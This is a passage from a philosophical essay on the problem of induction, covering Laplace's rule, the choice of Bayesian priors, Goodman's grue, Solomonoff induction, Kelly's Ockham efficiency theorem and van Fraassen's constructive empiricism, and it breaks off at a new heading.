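Priors can reverse learning as well as slow it. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes an urn of red and white balls from which someone has drawn nine balls, three of them red. One observer believes that the urn's maker picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and gave every ball that probability of being red. She can use the general form of Laplace's rule, which gives the probability of another success after *r* successes in *n* trials as (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For her, the next ball is red with probability 4/11. A second observer believes that the urn started with ten red and ten white balls. Seven of the remaining eleven would then be red, so for him the probability is 7/11.

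Both observers would have given red a probability of 1/2 before the first draw. After seeing the same nine balls, one expected fewer reds and the other expected more, and neither made an arithmetic mistake. Yudkowsky applies the idea to the sun. Someone certain that each sunrise depends on drawing a slip of paper marked "yes" from a barrel that holds only a limited number of them would grow less confident with each dawn, because every sunrise would use one up.

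With some priors, past observations don't change what we should expect next. In Yudkowsky's *Inductive Bias* (2007), a monkey fills an urn with ten balls, each with an independent 1/4 chance of being red. If we know this and draw three red balls in a row, the probability that the next is red is still 1/4, because the colour of one ball is no evidence about the others. With the even spread over θ it would be 4/5, and if we knew that the urn started with five balls of each colour, it would be 2/7.

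We get the same result as with the monkey's urn if we try to be as fair as possible. Suppose the man lists every possible sequence of sunrises and failures and gives them all equal credence. Three days give eight sequences, each with credence 1/8. After two sunrises, only two sequences remain, one in which the sun rises on the third day and one in which it doesn't. They have equal credence, so the probability of a third sunrise is 1/2. After 10,000 sunrises, the probability of another is still 1/2. The man follows Bayes' rule perfectly, yet he never comes to think a sunrise more likely than not.

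Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct a logic of induction, saw this consequence and applied the principle of indifference differently. He gave equal credence to each possible total number of successes, then divided each total's credence equally among the sequences with that total.

| Sunrises in three days | Number of sequences | Credence in each sequence, if all sequences are equal | Credence in each sequence, if all totals are equal |
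|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Two sunrises followed by a third now have a credence of 1/4, and two sunrises followed by a failure have a credence of 1/12. The first sequence is three times as probable as the second, so after two sunrises the probability of a third is 3/4, the same as under Laplace's rule. The two rules give the same probability for any number of days.

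Both ways of assigning credence treat the possibilities on some list equally, and the principle of indifference does not determine which list to use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar conflict that Keynes discussed. Suppose we know only that a unit mass of some liquid has a volume between 1 and 3. If we are indifferent about the volume, it is as likely to be below 2 as above it. The density is 1 divided by the volume, so it lies between 1/3 and 1. If we are indifferent about the density, the volume is as likely to be below 1.5 as above it, which contradicts the first result.

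Statisticians who want a prior that expresses ignorance run into the same trouble. In 1946 Jeffreys recommended one that puts more weight near 0 and 1 than Laplace's does. After *n* successes in a row, it gives another success a probability of (*n* + 1/2)/(*n* + 1). After 10,000 sunrises, the probability that the sun fails to rise tomorrow is then about half what Laplace's rule gives. Martin and colleagues ask why two priors that both claim to express ignorance should lead to different answers from the same data. The difference hardly matters after so many sunrises, but it shows that ignorance alone doesn't determine the probability.

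Carnap eventually described a range of methods that differ only in a number he called λ. For a yes-or-no question, the probability of another success after *n* successes in a row is (*n* + λ/2)/(*n* + λ). When λ is 0, a single sunrise makes the next one certain. When λ is 2, the formula is Laplace's rule. As λ grows, the man needs more sunrises to reach the same confidence, and if λ is infinite, he always gives the next sunrise a probability of 1/2. Carnap thought that a scientist may change her method "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". That is a reasonable attitude to a tool, but it gives up the idea that logic alone determines what the sunrises justify.

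### What a record of successes leaves out

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell used the example of a chicken to show that mere repetition can mislead. If a man has fed the chicken on each of the last 100 days, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 101/102, or about 0.99, that he will feed it the next day. This probability has risen every day and is highest on the morning he comes to wring its neck. If Laplace's model justifies the man who counted sunrises in expecting another, it also justifies the chicken in expecting to be fed.

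The farmer could have predicted when the feeding would end, because he knew why he was feeding the chicken. Suppose he always fattens his birds for 100 days. A chicken that knew this would have been sure of its food for the first 99 days and would have known that the hundredth was dangerous. To a chicken that only counts past feedings, the hundredth day looks like the ninety-ninth, except that the record is one day longer.

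Stars are a similar case that doesn't involve anyone's intentions. A star like the sun shines steadily for billions of years, and for most of that time someone who only recorded its brightness would have no warning of a change. The sun shines by turning about 600 million tonnes of hydrogen into helium every second. The hydrogen it can use is mostly in its hot core and makes up roughly a tenth of its mass, or 2 × 10²⁶ tonnes. That is enough for about ten billion years in total, and the sun is about 4.6 billion years old. When the fuel in the core runs out, the sun will swell enormously and may swallow the earth. If a record of sunrises went back to the earth's first dawn, the probability that Laplace's rule gives to another sunrise would keep rising until the last one.

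Knowing the mechanism can make someone more or less confident than the record alone would. After giving odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, Laplace added that the number would be "incomparably greater" for someone who understood what regulates the days and seasons. Compared with someone using Laplace's rule, an astronomer today is far more confident that the sun will rise every day for the next 5,000 years, and far less confident that it will rise ten billion years from now.

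Her advantage also comes from past experience, but of many more kinds of thing than sunrises. She knows about the sun's fuel because physicists have studied nuclear reactions in laboratories and astronomers have observed other stars at every stage of their lives, including many that have already used up the hydrogen in their cores. Even someone who understands a mechanism can't always predict when a pattern will end. Physicists understand radioactive decay well and can say that a radium atom has an even chance of surviving the next 1,600 years or so, but they can't say when a particular atom will decay.

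The chicken's reasoning fails because Laplace's model treats the order of observations as irrelevant. In that model, a hundred successes followed by a failure are as probable as a failure followed by a hundred successes. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this property exchangeability, and suggests that it is a natural way to make precise Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who assumes exchangeability for an endless series of yes-or-no observations must reason as if they were tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. This is sensible for balls drawn from an urn and put back, but not for a chicken, which can be killed after a hundred days of feeding but not before them. So Laplace's model already assumes the uniformity of nature that Hume asked about, before the man has counted any sunrises.

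### Coherence and the choice of a prior

Costa thinks that Hume's problem disappears if we stop asking for proof that nature is uniform. He follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, for whom probability theory extends logic to cases where our information is incomplete. On this view a probability describes a person's information, so it belongs to the map. The reasoner only has to keep her credences consistent with one another and revise them by Bayes' rule when she learns something. She doesn't have to claim that the sun will go on rising. If it fails to rise once in 10,000 days, the rule that raised her confidence will lower it. With an even spread over θ, her credence in a sunrise the next day will be 10,000/10,002, or about 0.9998, and any credence she had in "always" will fall to zero.

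This is a good account of how to respond to surprises, but it doesn't answer Hume. The people who drew opposite lessons from the urn were all consistent, and so is the man who says 1/2 after every sunrise. Yudkowsky points out in a comment on his *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (2007) that updating by Bayes' rule guarantees only consistency, just as five maps of a city can match each other and still be wrong about the city. Costa concedes that logic does not determine the prior and that choosing one takes judgement.

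Jaynes proposed choosing, from the priors consistent with what we know, the one with the greatest entropy, which is a measure of how evenly credence is spread. The aim is to assume nothing beyond what we know, but we still have to decide what to spread the credence over. If we have no constraints and spread it evenly over sequences of events, past days don't change our prediction for the next one, whereas if we spread it evenly over the values of θ, we get Laplace's rule. The even spread over θ works better only because we have already assumed that the days share a common chance.

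Subjective Bayesians draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty. *Testing for Priors* lists Leonard Savage, de Finetti, Brian Skyrms and Richard Jeffrey as holding that coherence is the only requirement on a prior, so any coherent prior is as good as any other. On their view, 10,000 sunrises justify a person in expecting another only if her prior already treated past sunrises as a guide to future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a milder version, on which Bayes' rule is like deductive logic. We can use it to work out what follows from our assumptions and observations, but the assumptions must come from somewhere else.

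Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior stops mattering as evidence accumulates. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved that, under certain conditions, people who give zero credence to exactly the same claims will almost certainly come to agree. The theorem doesn't apply to Laplace and Jeffreys, because Laplace gives zero credence to the claim that the sun will always rise and Jeffreys doesn't. More sunrises drive them further apart on that question. The theorem also sets no limit on how long agreement will take. The philosopher John Earman pointed out that "almost certainly" means with probability one according to the priors themselves, so someone who gives no credence to the cases where she would never find the truth is bound to think that she will find it.

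Popper and David Miller made a more radical claim in 1983, that probability cannot support induction whatever the prior. Take the hypothesis that the sun rises on both of the next two days. With Laplace's prior, the first sunrise raises its probability from 1/3 to 2/3. Popper and Miller divide the hypothesis into two parts. One is that the sun rises on the first day, which the first sunrise establishes. The other is that *if* it rises on the first day, it rises on the second. They say only this second part goes beyond the evidence. The first sunrise lowers its probability from 5/6 to 2/3. They proved that something similar happens for every hypothesis and all evidence, and concluded that evidence always counts against the part of a hypothesis that it doesn't prove.

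The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on how they divide the hypothesis. They count the "if" statement as true whenever the sun fails to rise on the first day, whatever happens on the second, so its probability starts high and falls when the sun does rise on the first day. But the man wants to know whether the sun will rise on the second day, and the probability of that goes up from 1/2 to 2/3.

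Some statisticians have tried to avoid priors. Costa discusses a 2025 proposal by Y. Lee that replaces probability with a measure called confidence. As long as every observation has been a success, Lee's method assigns a confidence of 1 to the claim that the regularity always holds, and after the first failure it assigns 0. A single sunrise would therefore be enough for full confidence that the sun always rises. Costa fairly objects that this is a rule about when to act as if a claim were true, and that it gives no reason to believe the claim.

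Martin and colleagues offer a more cautious alternative. For each possible value of θ, the chance of success on each trial, they ask how probable a result that fits no better than the actual one would be if θ had that value. They set aside values for which this probability is very low. After ten successes in ten trials, the usual 95 per cent standard leaves every θ from about 0.73 to 1. "Always" remains possible, but it gets no positive support, however long the run, because values of θ slightly below 1 fit just as well.

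They then predict the next trial by choosing the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected error. After ten successes, the probability of another lies between Laplace's 11/12 and Jeffreys's 21/22. This method removes the arbitrary prior, and its estimates have reliability guarantees that hold for every value of θ. But it still assumes that the trials are independent and that θ is constant. A chicken that used it after ten days of feeding would be more than 90 per cent confident of being fed on the eleventh, but would know no more about what the farmer was planning.

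## Simplicity as a rule for belief

If asked why they expect the sun to keep rising, many people would say that an unbroken pattern is simpler than one that stops tonight. They would be appealing to Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler theories are better when other things are equal. It is named after the fourteenth-century friar William of Ockham, though modern versions have little to do with what he wrote.

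An appeal to simplicity may be a rule for the map, that we should give simpler hypotheses more credence, or a statement about the territory, that the world is simple. Isaac Newton included both in his *Principia* (1687). His first rule of reasoning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* reproduces, was to admit no more causes of natural things than are true and sufficient to explain how they appear. He then added that "Nature is pleased with simplicity, and affects not the pomp of superfluous causes". The rule is advice to investigators, but the remark is a claim about nature that is true or false whatever investigators do. Anyone who uses the claim to support the rule needs evidence for it, and that evidence would have to come from theories that scientists chose partly for their simplicity.

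One can follow the rule without believing the remark. A detective may look for a lone burglar until the facts rule one out, without thinking that most burglars work alone. A weaker rule is to adopt the simpler hypothesis as a working theory without necessarily believing it. This is easier to defend, since simple theories are usually easier to use, but someone who wants to know whether to expect a sunrise needs a rule for belief.

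### Theories that no evidence can separate

Two theories are empirically equivalent when they fit the same observations equally well. The likelihood ratio between them is then 1, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. *The Simplicity of Physical Laws* (Chen 2023) gives an example from Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism.

In the standard version, the world contains charged particles and an electromagnetic field, which has a definite strength and direction at every point and moment. Maxwell's equations describe how the field behaves, and another law gives the force it exerts on each particle. Chen's rival version has particles but no field. It keeps all the standard laws and adds an enormously long one, which lists the value the field would have had at every point and moment. The particles respond to these listed values exactly as they would to a real field, so they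 move in the same way.

No experiment can distinguish the two versions, because the result of an experiment is always an arrangement of particles, such as the position of a pointer or ink on a page. A physicist who started with odds of 1 to 1 between them would still have the same odds after a million experiments. Almost any physicist would prefer the version with the field, and in Bayesian terms only the prior can express that preference.

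The rival is simpler by one measure, though, since it has fewer kinds of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the number of kinds of thing that a theory postulates from the simplicity of its principles, and notes that simplifying one often complicates the other. Astronomers who postulated Neptune before anyone could observe it directly added an object to the solar system, but they could then explain the disturbed orbits of other planets without complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Chen makes the same trade when he accepts a field to keep the laws short.

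Other rivals agree only about what people have observed so far. Chen invents a law on which force equals mass times acceleration until some time *t*, after which

*F* = (8*m*⁹ − *m*⁵/7 + π*m*³ + *km*² + *m*) *a*.

If *t* is next Tuesday, this law and Newton's have fitted every measurement equally well. Next Wednesday's measurements would distinguish between the two laws, but an engineer designing a bridge today doesn't have those measurements.

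### What counts as simple?

Applying the rule requires some way to tell which of two hypotheses is simpler, and the American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a hard test for any proposal. Fitzpatrick (2013) discusses a version of it in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, in which an emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before a certain date, say the start of 2050, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colours for the emeralds that miners will dig up from 2050 on. Under the second hypothesis those emeralds would be blue, but no stone would have to change colour.

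Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" does not make "green" simpler, because which definition mentions a date depends on which words a language starts with. He introduced a partner for "grue", called "bleen". An emerald is bleen if someone first observes it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their ordinary colour words would need no definition of "grue", but their definition of "green" would mention a date. They would say that "green" applies to grue things first observed before 2050 and to bleen things that are not.

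So the length of a sentence does not determine which hypothesis is simpler. An adequate account of simplicity must give a better reason for favouring green over grue than that English happens to have a word for green.

### Credence has to run out

One defence of the rule uses only the laws of probability. Credences in rival hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 100 rivals can have a credence of 0.01 or more. Whatever credence above zero we pick, only finitely many rivals can reach it. If we measure each hypothesis by the length of its shortest statement, those rivals have a maximum length, and every longer hypothesis must have less than the credence we picked.

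*Justifying Induction* calls this a weak form of the razor, and concedes that nobody can prove the stronger form that people use in practice. This form is so weak that a person could satisfy it while putting 99 per cent of her credence on hypotheses between one million and two million letters long, and treating all the short ones as almost certainly false. Her credence would still tail off for hypotheses longer than two million letters, as the mathematics requires, but scientists hardly ever compare hypotheses of that length.

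The argument also has little to do with simplicity. Credence must tail off along any endless list of rival hypotheses, including one ordered by ugliness or one written in the grue-speakers' vocabulary. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that probabilities generally correspond to description lengths. Given anyone's credences, we can design a code in which a hypothesis with credence 1/8 has a label three binary digits long and one with credence 1/1,024 has a label ten digits long. In that code, the hypotheses the person finds most probable always have the shortest labels. Since everyone prefers simplicity by some measure, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses has no content until someone specifies the measure.

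### Weighing hypotheses by the length of a program

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of a computer program, a measure that seemed not to depend on anyone's taste. Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* explains the attraction with a joke by the novelist Robert Heinlein, that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. This is short in English only because the listener already knows what a witch is. Likewise, it takes much longer to teach someone Maxwell's equations than to say that an angry god threw the lightning, but a program that simulates the equations is far easier to write than one that simulates an angry mind.

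Solomonoff's method works as follows.

1. Write the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, for example with a 1 for each day on which the sun rises.
2. Choose a universal programming language, which is one in which people can write any program that a computer could run.
3. Give every program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in binary digits, so that each extra digit halves the weight.
4. Add up the weights of all the programs whose output starts with a given string, leaving out any program that merely adds unnecessary digits to another. The total is the prior probability of that string.
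5. To find the probability that the next digit is a 1, divide the prior probability of the string followed by a 1 by the prior probability of the string.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, suggests thinking of the prior roughly as the probability that a computer would output the string if fed random digits as a program. Short programs are more likely to come up by chance.

A program that prints 1 for ever is very short. A program that prints 10,000 1s and then switches to 0 has to contain the number 10,000 and an instruction to switch. If that takes 30 extra binary digits, its weight is about a billion times smaller, so a man who has seen 10,000 sunrises will think the unbroken pattern much more probable. Hypotheses that merely repeat the data also get smaller weights. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. The hypothesis that somebody rigged it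 to produce exactly this sequence fits 64 times better than the hypothesis that it is fair. But a program for the rigged coin has to store the six results, which takes six extra digits and makes its weight 64 times smaller, cancelling the advantage.

If the observations come from a source that a computer could imitate, perhaps using randomness, then with probability 1 the method's predictions come ever closer to the true probabilities.

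The reason is simple when chance plays no part. Suppose a program 300 digits long generates the whole endless sequence of observations. Its weight of 2^(−300) contributes to the prior probability of every initial stretch of the sequence, so that probability is always at least 2^(−300). But the probability of a stretch is at most the product of the probabilities that the method gave to each of its digits in turn. Each time the method gives the actual next digit a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 300 times. By the same reasoning, the method can give the actual next digit a probability below 0.99 at most about 20,700 times in total.

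In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Sterkenburg rejected the argument that a method with a preference for simplicity finds the truth because of that preference. The proof assumes that a computer could imitate the source, and beyond that it uses only the fact that the true program has some weight above zero. If we gave large weights to many long programs and small weights to short ones, the number of possible mistakes would change, but the predictions would still converge as long as no program had a weight of zero.

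That is an assumption about the territory. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) think it covers essentially any natural environment we can conceive of. They cite the mathematician John von Neumann, who claimed that if someone told him precisely what a machine could not do, he could always make a machine that did it, though they admit this isn't quite correct. Sterkenburg replies that the assumption, though very general, still excludes some possibilities and is hard to evaluate. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, was not subject to the same limits of computation as statisticians. The assumption is much weaker than the claim that the world is simple, because the shortest program for the world might be trillions of digits long. Other writers go further and use the same mathematics as a theory of what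 the world is.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam found a general reason in 1963. For any prediction method that a computer can run, somebody could write a program that applies the method to the digits so far and then outputs a digit that the method gave a probability of at most 50 per cent. The method will never learn to predict the sequence this program generates. So every method that people could use fails on some pattern that a computer could produce.

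The choice of programming language is a more serious problem for anyone who hoped to avoid relying on taste. Neth contrasts "natural" languages with "gruesome" ones. A gruesome universal language could have a one-word command for printing 10,000 1s followed by endless 0s, but need a long program to print endless 1s. With that language, Solomonoff's method could predict after 10,000 sunrises that the sun will not rise tomorrow.

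Defenders of the method answer that, for any two universal languages, a program of fixed length can translate one into the other. Changing the language therefore changes the length of the shortest program for any string by at most a fixed amount, so the predictions of the two versions almost certainly converge in the long run. But the fixed amount may be as large as we like, and convergence in the long run gives the man with 10,000 sunrises no reason to choose one language over the other tonight.

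Even convergence in the long run helps less than it seems to. Defenders answer objections like Putnam's by saying that we can use approximations that a computer can run, such as one that stops searching for shorter programs after a fixed time. Neth shows that this answer undermines their reply about convergence. Every usable approximation gives zero credence to some sequence that a computer could generate, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. People using different approximations might therefore move towards total disagreement as they received the same evidence. Sterkenburg adds that any usable method of prediction counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method, given a suitable choice of language. Although Solomonoff made the measure of simplicity precise, grue-speakers can have a precise measure too.

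### Changing one's mind less often

The philosopher Kevin Kelly thinks that Bayesian defences of the razor are circular, because they favour simple theories from the start. In *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson also dismiss the defence that simpler theories predict better. Simpler theories may do so when data are noisy, but predicting well is different from finding the true explanation. For example, the number of ashtrays in people's homes may predict cancer rates accurately, but a government should not expect to prevent cancer by banning ashtrays.

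The requirement that a method eventually reach the truth doesn't single out simplicity either. A person can insist on a complicated theory until some chosen date, go back to the simple one if the complications have not appeared, and still reach the truth. Kelly proposes asking how often people have to change their minds on the way.

Fitzpatrick illustrates this with the emeralds. Suppose we know that either all emeralds are green, or miners will find green ones until some unknown date and blue ones from then on. Anna says "all green" until she sees a blue emerald, and then says that the change came on that date. She changes her mind at most once. Ben starts by saying that the change will come in 2050. If miners are still finding green emeralds in 2050, he has to give this up. If they keep finding green ones, he must eventually say "all green", because otherwise he would never reach the truth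 if all emeralds are green. A blue emerald may then turn up in 2060, and he would have to change his mind again. If the change does come in 2050, Ben will have been right from the start and Anna will have changed her mind once. But neither knows when it will come, so Kelly compares their worst cases, which are one change for Anna and two for Ben.

A similar argument applies more generally, for example when scientists want to know whether a relationship is a straight line, a parabola, a cubic or a curve of some higher degree. A very flat parabola can look like a straight line until measurements become precise enough. A scientist who always chooses the lowest degree that fits the data will change her mind at most *n* times if the truth is *n* steps up from the straight line. Suppose another scientist jumps to the *n*th step too soon. The data may then look straight for so long that he has to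 return to the straight line, because he wants to be sure of reaching the truth if it is straight. The complications may then appear one at a time and take him up all *n* steps, so he changes his mind *n* + 1 times.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson prove a theorem about methods that are certain to reach the truth eventually. They group the possible worlds by how complex the truth is. The methods that keep the worst case as low as possible in every group are exactly those that never adopt any theory but the simplest one that fits, and never drop it while it remains the simplest. Choosing theories by a random procedure does no better. The proof assumes that every complication will eventually show up, that scientists keep track of each one they find, and that each theory corresponds to exactly one set of complications.

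The theorem does not require the world to be simple. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician and a friend of Kelly's, writes in his notebook entry *Occam's Razor* (2016) that experience flatly contradicts any hope that the truth is simple, but that the razor is valuable as a guide to inquiry. He knows of almost no justification for it besides Kelly's that avoids begging the question, changing the subject or making massive assumptions about the world. He also finds some of the definitions in the theorems, including that of complexity, less than compelling.

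Kelly's measure of a theory's complexity depends on the problem scientists are trying to solve and on how many times they may still have to change their minds if the theory is true. Fitzpatrick notes that this measure does not depend on how the theories are worded, so it seems to pass Goodman's test. But it depends on which answers are possible. Anna and Ben took for granted that emeralds are either all green or green up to some date. The grue-speakers might take for granted that emeralds are either all grue or grue up to some date and bleen afterwards. On that assumption, someone who starts with "all grue" changes their mind at most once. Anna, who starts with "all green", may have to drop it when the emeralds of 2050 turn out to be blue, and later drop "all grue" as well. Kelly's argument shows which answer to try first, but someone still has to choose the list of possible answers, as with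 the principle of indifference.

Fitzpatrick himself objects that the argument cannot help with Maxwell's theory, since no method is certain to find the truth when two theories agree about all possible evidence. Kelly accepts this. Fitzpatrick also objects that the argument gives no reason for confidence in a theory's predictions, and people need to know whether those are likely to be right when they board an aircraft or decide where to build a nuclear reactor. Kelly replies that a preference for simplicity should count as a reason for belief because it leads people to stable true beliefs by the most direct route, and that those who hold their theories half-heartedly take longer to get there. This is a good reason for Anna to commit herself to "all green" while she keeps looking. But it doesn't make the next emerald any more likely to be green, and Kelly himself has written that the razor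 "helps you find the truth without indicating what the truth is". His argument supports the weaker rule, about which theory to work with.

### Taking the rule as basic

Chen holds that, other things being equal, simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature, and that this principle needs no further justification. He reaches it by reflecting on particular judgements. We think that we have good reason to prefer Maxwell's theory with a field to the version with the endless list, and they differ mainly in that the first has simpler laws, so simplicity must be a guide to what the laws are. He also argues that science is impossible without induction, which Hume showed nobody can justify without circularity, so we must start from some assumption. We already trust our senses and assume that no demon is deceiving us, even though we can't prove that we're right to.

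Chen argues that simplicity is a better starting point than the uniformity of nature, which Hume thought we assume. If uniformity means that events are alike everywhere, it is false, because what happens on earth is very unlike what happens in the core of the sun. If it means that the same laws hold everywhere and always, it excludes nothing, because we can state even a law that changes next Tuesday as a single law that holds at all times and includes a clause about Tuesday. A preference for simple laws counts against that law, but not against one on which forces weaken steadily with time according to a short formula. Chen thinks people could discover such a law by ordinary scientific methods.

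He also imagines a world whose matter forms the Mandelbrot set, an intricate pattern in the plane. A point *c* belongs to the set if the numbers you get by starting with 0 and repeatedly squaring and adding *c* don't grow without limit. If *c* is −1, the numbers are −1, 0, −1, 0 and so on, so −1 belongs to the set. If *c* is 1, they are 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and so on without limit, so 1 does not. The pattern has new detail at every scale, and the detail never exactly repeats. Yet the inhabitants could work out the whole pattern from a part if they looked for a simple rule. Someone who follows Chen's rule therefore expects the laws to be simple, though the events they produce may be very complicated. He thinks that philosophers need the rule whatever they take a law to be.

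The main difficulty with defences like this one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions, is that they can be hard to tell from having no defence. Someone who thought complicated laws were more likely could also call her preference basic, and Chen would have no premise to persuade her with. But he can fairly reply that Hume's argument leaves everybody in this position, and that it is better to state the assumption openly than to hide it in the choice of a prior or a programming language.

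Chen also gives up on measuring simplicity exactly. Laws may be simple in having few adjustable constants, short statements or unified concepts, and he sees no precise way to weigh these against each other. He compares moral judgement, where people disagree about hard cases but hardly anyone doubts that helping a neighbour in need is better than poisoning his cat. The choice between Maxwell's two versions is a similarly easy case, and most people would say the same of the choice between green and grue. But grue-speakers would find it just as easy to choose grue. Chen's wider list of guides to the laws includes the naturalness of the properties they mention, and he thinks that an equation which relies too heavily on unnatural, grue-like properties is less likely to be a law. This gives the right answer about the emeralds, but it adds a second basic preference.

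### Weaker theories are more likely to be true

Even someone who accepts the rule has to state it carefully, because in its usual form it contradicts the laws of probability. Harold Jeffreys, who wanted to give some credence to claims that something always holds, also proposed a formula for the prior probability of a law. For a law in the form of a differential equation, he gave a prior of 2^(−*k*), where *k* is the sum of the equation's order, its degree and the absolute values of its coefficients. An equation with a *k* of 4 would get 1/16, and one with a *k* of 7 would get 1/128. On this approach, the hypothesis that a relationship has the form *y* = *a* + *bx* is more probable than the hypothesis that it has the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*². But the first can't be more probable than the second, because every straight line also has the second form, with *c* = 0.

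Popper objected that every straight line also has the second form, with *c* equal to 0. If the first hypothesis is true, then so is the second, which rules out less. A claim can never be more probable than something that follows from it, so the simpler hypothesis cannot be the more probable one.

One reply is to require that *c* is not 0. The straight line and the parabola then exclude each other, so we may give a probability of 0.6 to the line and 0.3 to the parabola. The wider family, which includes both, gets 0.9, and there is no contradiction. This works well for curves, but the rule was supposed to compare any two theories, and now it applies only to those that exclude each other.

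Chen prefers to change what the rule is about. His example compares general relativity, whose law is Einstein's equation, with an artificial theory that we can call GR+. According to GR+, the universe either obeys Einstein's equation or is one of a few arbitrary universes that break it. Since everything that GR allows GR+ allows too, GR+ must be at least as likely to be true. But it is a far worse candidate for a law of nature. A law must be true, while a truth need not be a law, and Chen's principle says only that simpler propositions are more likely to be *laws*. A physicist can therefore have credences like these:

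| Claim | Credence |
|---|---|
| GR+ is a law | 0.0001 |
| GR is a law | 0.6 |
| GR is true | 0.7 |
| GR+ is true | 0.7001 |

Simplicity explains why the second figure is higher than the first. Logic requires the third to be at least as high as the second, and the fourth at least as high as the third. The physicist is therefore consistent, and she can still say that GR is the better theory. This solution also applies to theories that, unlike curves of increasing degree, do not form a neat series.

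Because a law must be true, the physicist who has a credence of 0.6 that GR is a law must be at least 0.6 confident of everything that follows from it, including what it implies about tomorrow. A rule about laws can therefore support ordinary expectations. But Chen's principle only ranks each simple candidate above its more complicated rivals, and the simplest candidate could rank first with a credence of 0.001 if thousands of others had credences almost as high. Someone who wants to be confident about the sunrise must also decide how steeply credence falls as laws become more complicated. Jeffreys and Solomonoff gave definite answers, but both answers depend on a choice of notation. Chen deliberately leaves the matter open, because he thinks it may be too demanding to require a definite probability for every possible law.

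## Stopping at experience

Chen's physicist prefers Maxwell's theory with a field to the rival with an endless list of numbers, and thinks it is more likely to give the true laws. Bas van Fraassen would advise her to use the field version because it is far easier to work with, but to hold no opinion about whether the field exists. Both versions are right about every pointer reading she will ever take, and he sees no need for her to believe more than that.

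### Believing only what can be observed

Van Fraassen calls this view constructive empiricism. He set it out in *The Scientific Image* (1980), which also contains the story of the tower and its shadow. A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events is true, including those that nobody happens to observe. Someone who accepts a theory believes that it is empirically adequate and need not believe anything more. She still reads the theory literally, so she takes the sentence "There is an electromagnetic field" to be either true or false, but she doesn't have to decide which.

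She still believes a great deal. If she accepts modern astronomy, she expects the sun to rise over empty oceans and on mornings long after her death. Van Fraassen adds, in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, a chapter of the same book, that a physicist who accepts a theory also commits herself to describing new phenomena in its terms, and bets that she can do so without giving the theory up.

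For van Fraassen, the reasons for choosing a simpler theory are practical. He compares a theory to a name. "Cicero" has six letters, which is a fact about the name alone. It refers to a certain Roman, which is a fact about the name and the world. The Roman may have liked it better than "Tully", which would be a fact about the name and a person. Similarly, a theory's consistency depends on the theory alone, its truth and empirical adequacy depend also on the world, and the appeal of its simplicity depends on the people who use it. Simplicity gives us a reason to use a theory, but van Fraassen dismisses the idea that nature is probably simple, which he thinks nobody could hold without special metaphysical or theological beliefs.

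Van Fraassen does not think a theory must explain the regularities it describes in the way that it must be consistent. Newton published his theory of gravity without being able to say what causes gravity, and this could be excused in a way that contradicting himself could not. He also ignored Kepler's demand that a theory of the heavens explain why there are exactly six planets. Van Fraassen's more recent example is a pair of photons emitted by one atom. Whether one passes a polarising filter is correlated with whether the other passes a distant one, and quantum theory describes no mechanism that connects them. Physicists took an interest in theories with a hidden mechanism that predicted slightly different correlations, and experiments went against those theories. According to van Fraassen, physicists did not ask for a hidden mechanism that would leave every prediction unchanged. This is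 too strong as history, because in 1952 David Bohm published a theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum theory and in which particles always have definite positions. Some physicists and philosophers prefer Bohm's theory because of what it explains, which is a reason van Fraassen discounts.

Paul Feyerabend objected that scientists who cared only about observable facts would have stopped looking for explanations too early. In the nineteenth century the laws of heat seemed to work perfectly well on their own, yet physicists who tried to explain them by the motion of molecules made great discoveries. Van Fraassen agrees that the search was worthwhile, and points out that it produced theories whose claims about observable things we have more reason to believe. An empiricist can therefore recommend looking for explanations without believing the ones that scientists find.

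Van Fraassen's treatment of simplicity causes more trouble. A change in the laws of motion next Tuesday would be observable, so Newton's law and a version of it that changes on Tuesday can't both be empirically adequate. Anyone who accepts Newton's law believes that the other version is wrong about next Wednesday. But both fit everything observed so far, and van Fraassen denies that being simpler makes a theory more likely to be empirically adequate. It is hard to see what else could favour Newton's law. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) he accepted this consequence. He held that it is rational to believe anything that reason doesn't compel us to disbelieve, and that no rule of induction compels us to expect one future over another. On this view a person may expect the sun to rise tomorrow, but someone who expects otherwise isn't necessarily making a mistake. Constructive empiricism therefore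 frees us from having to justify beliefs about unobservable things such as fields, but it doesn't justify our expectations about what we will observe.

### Would success be a miracle?

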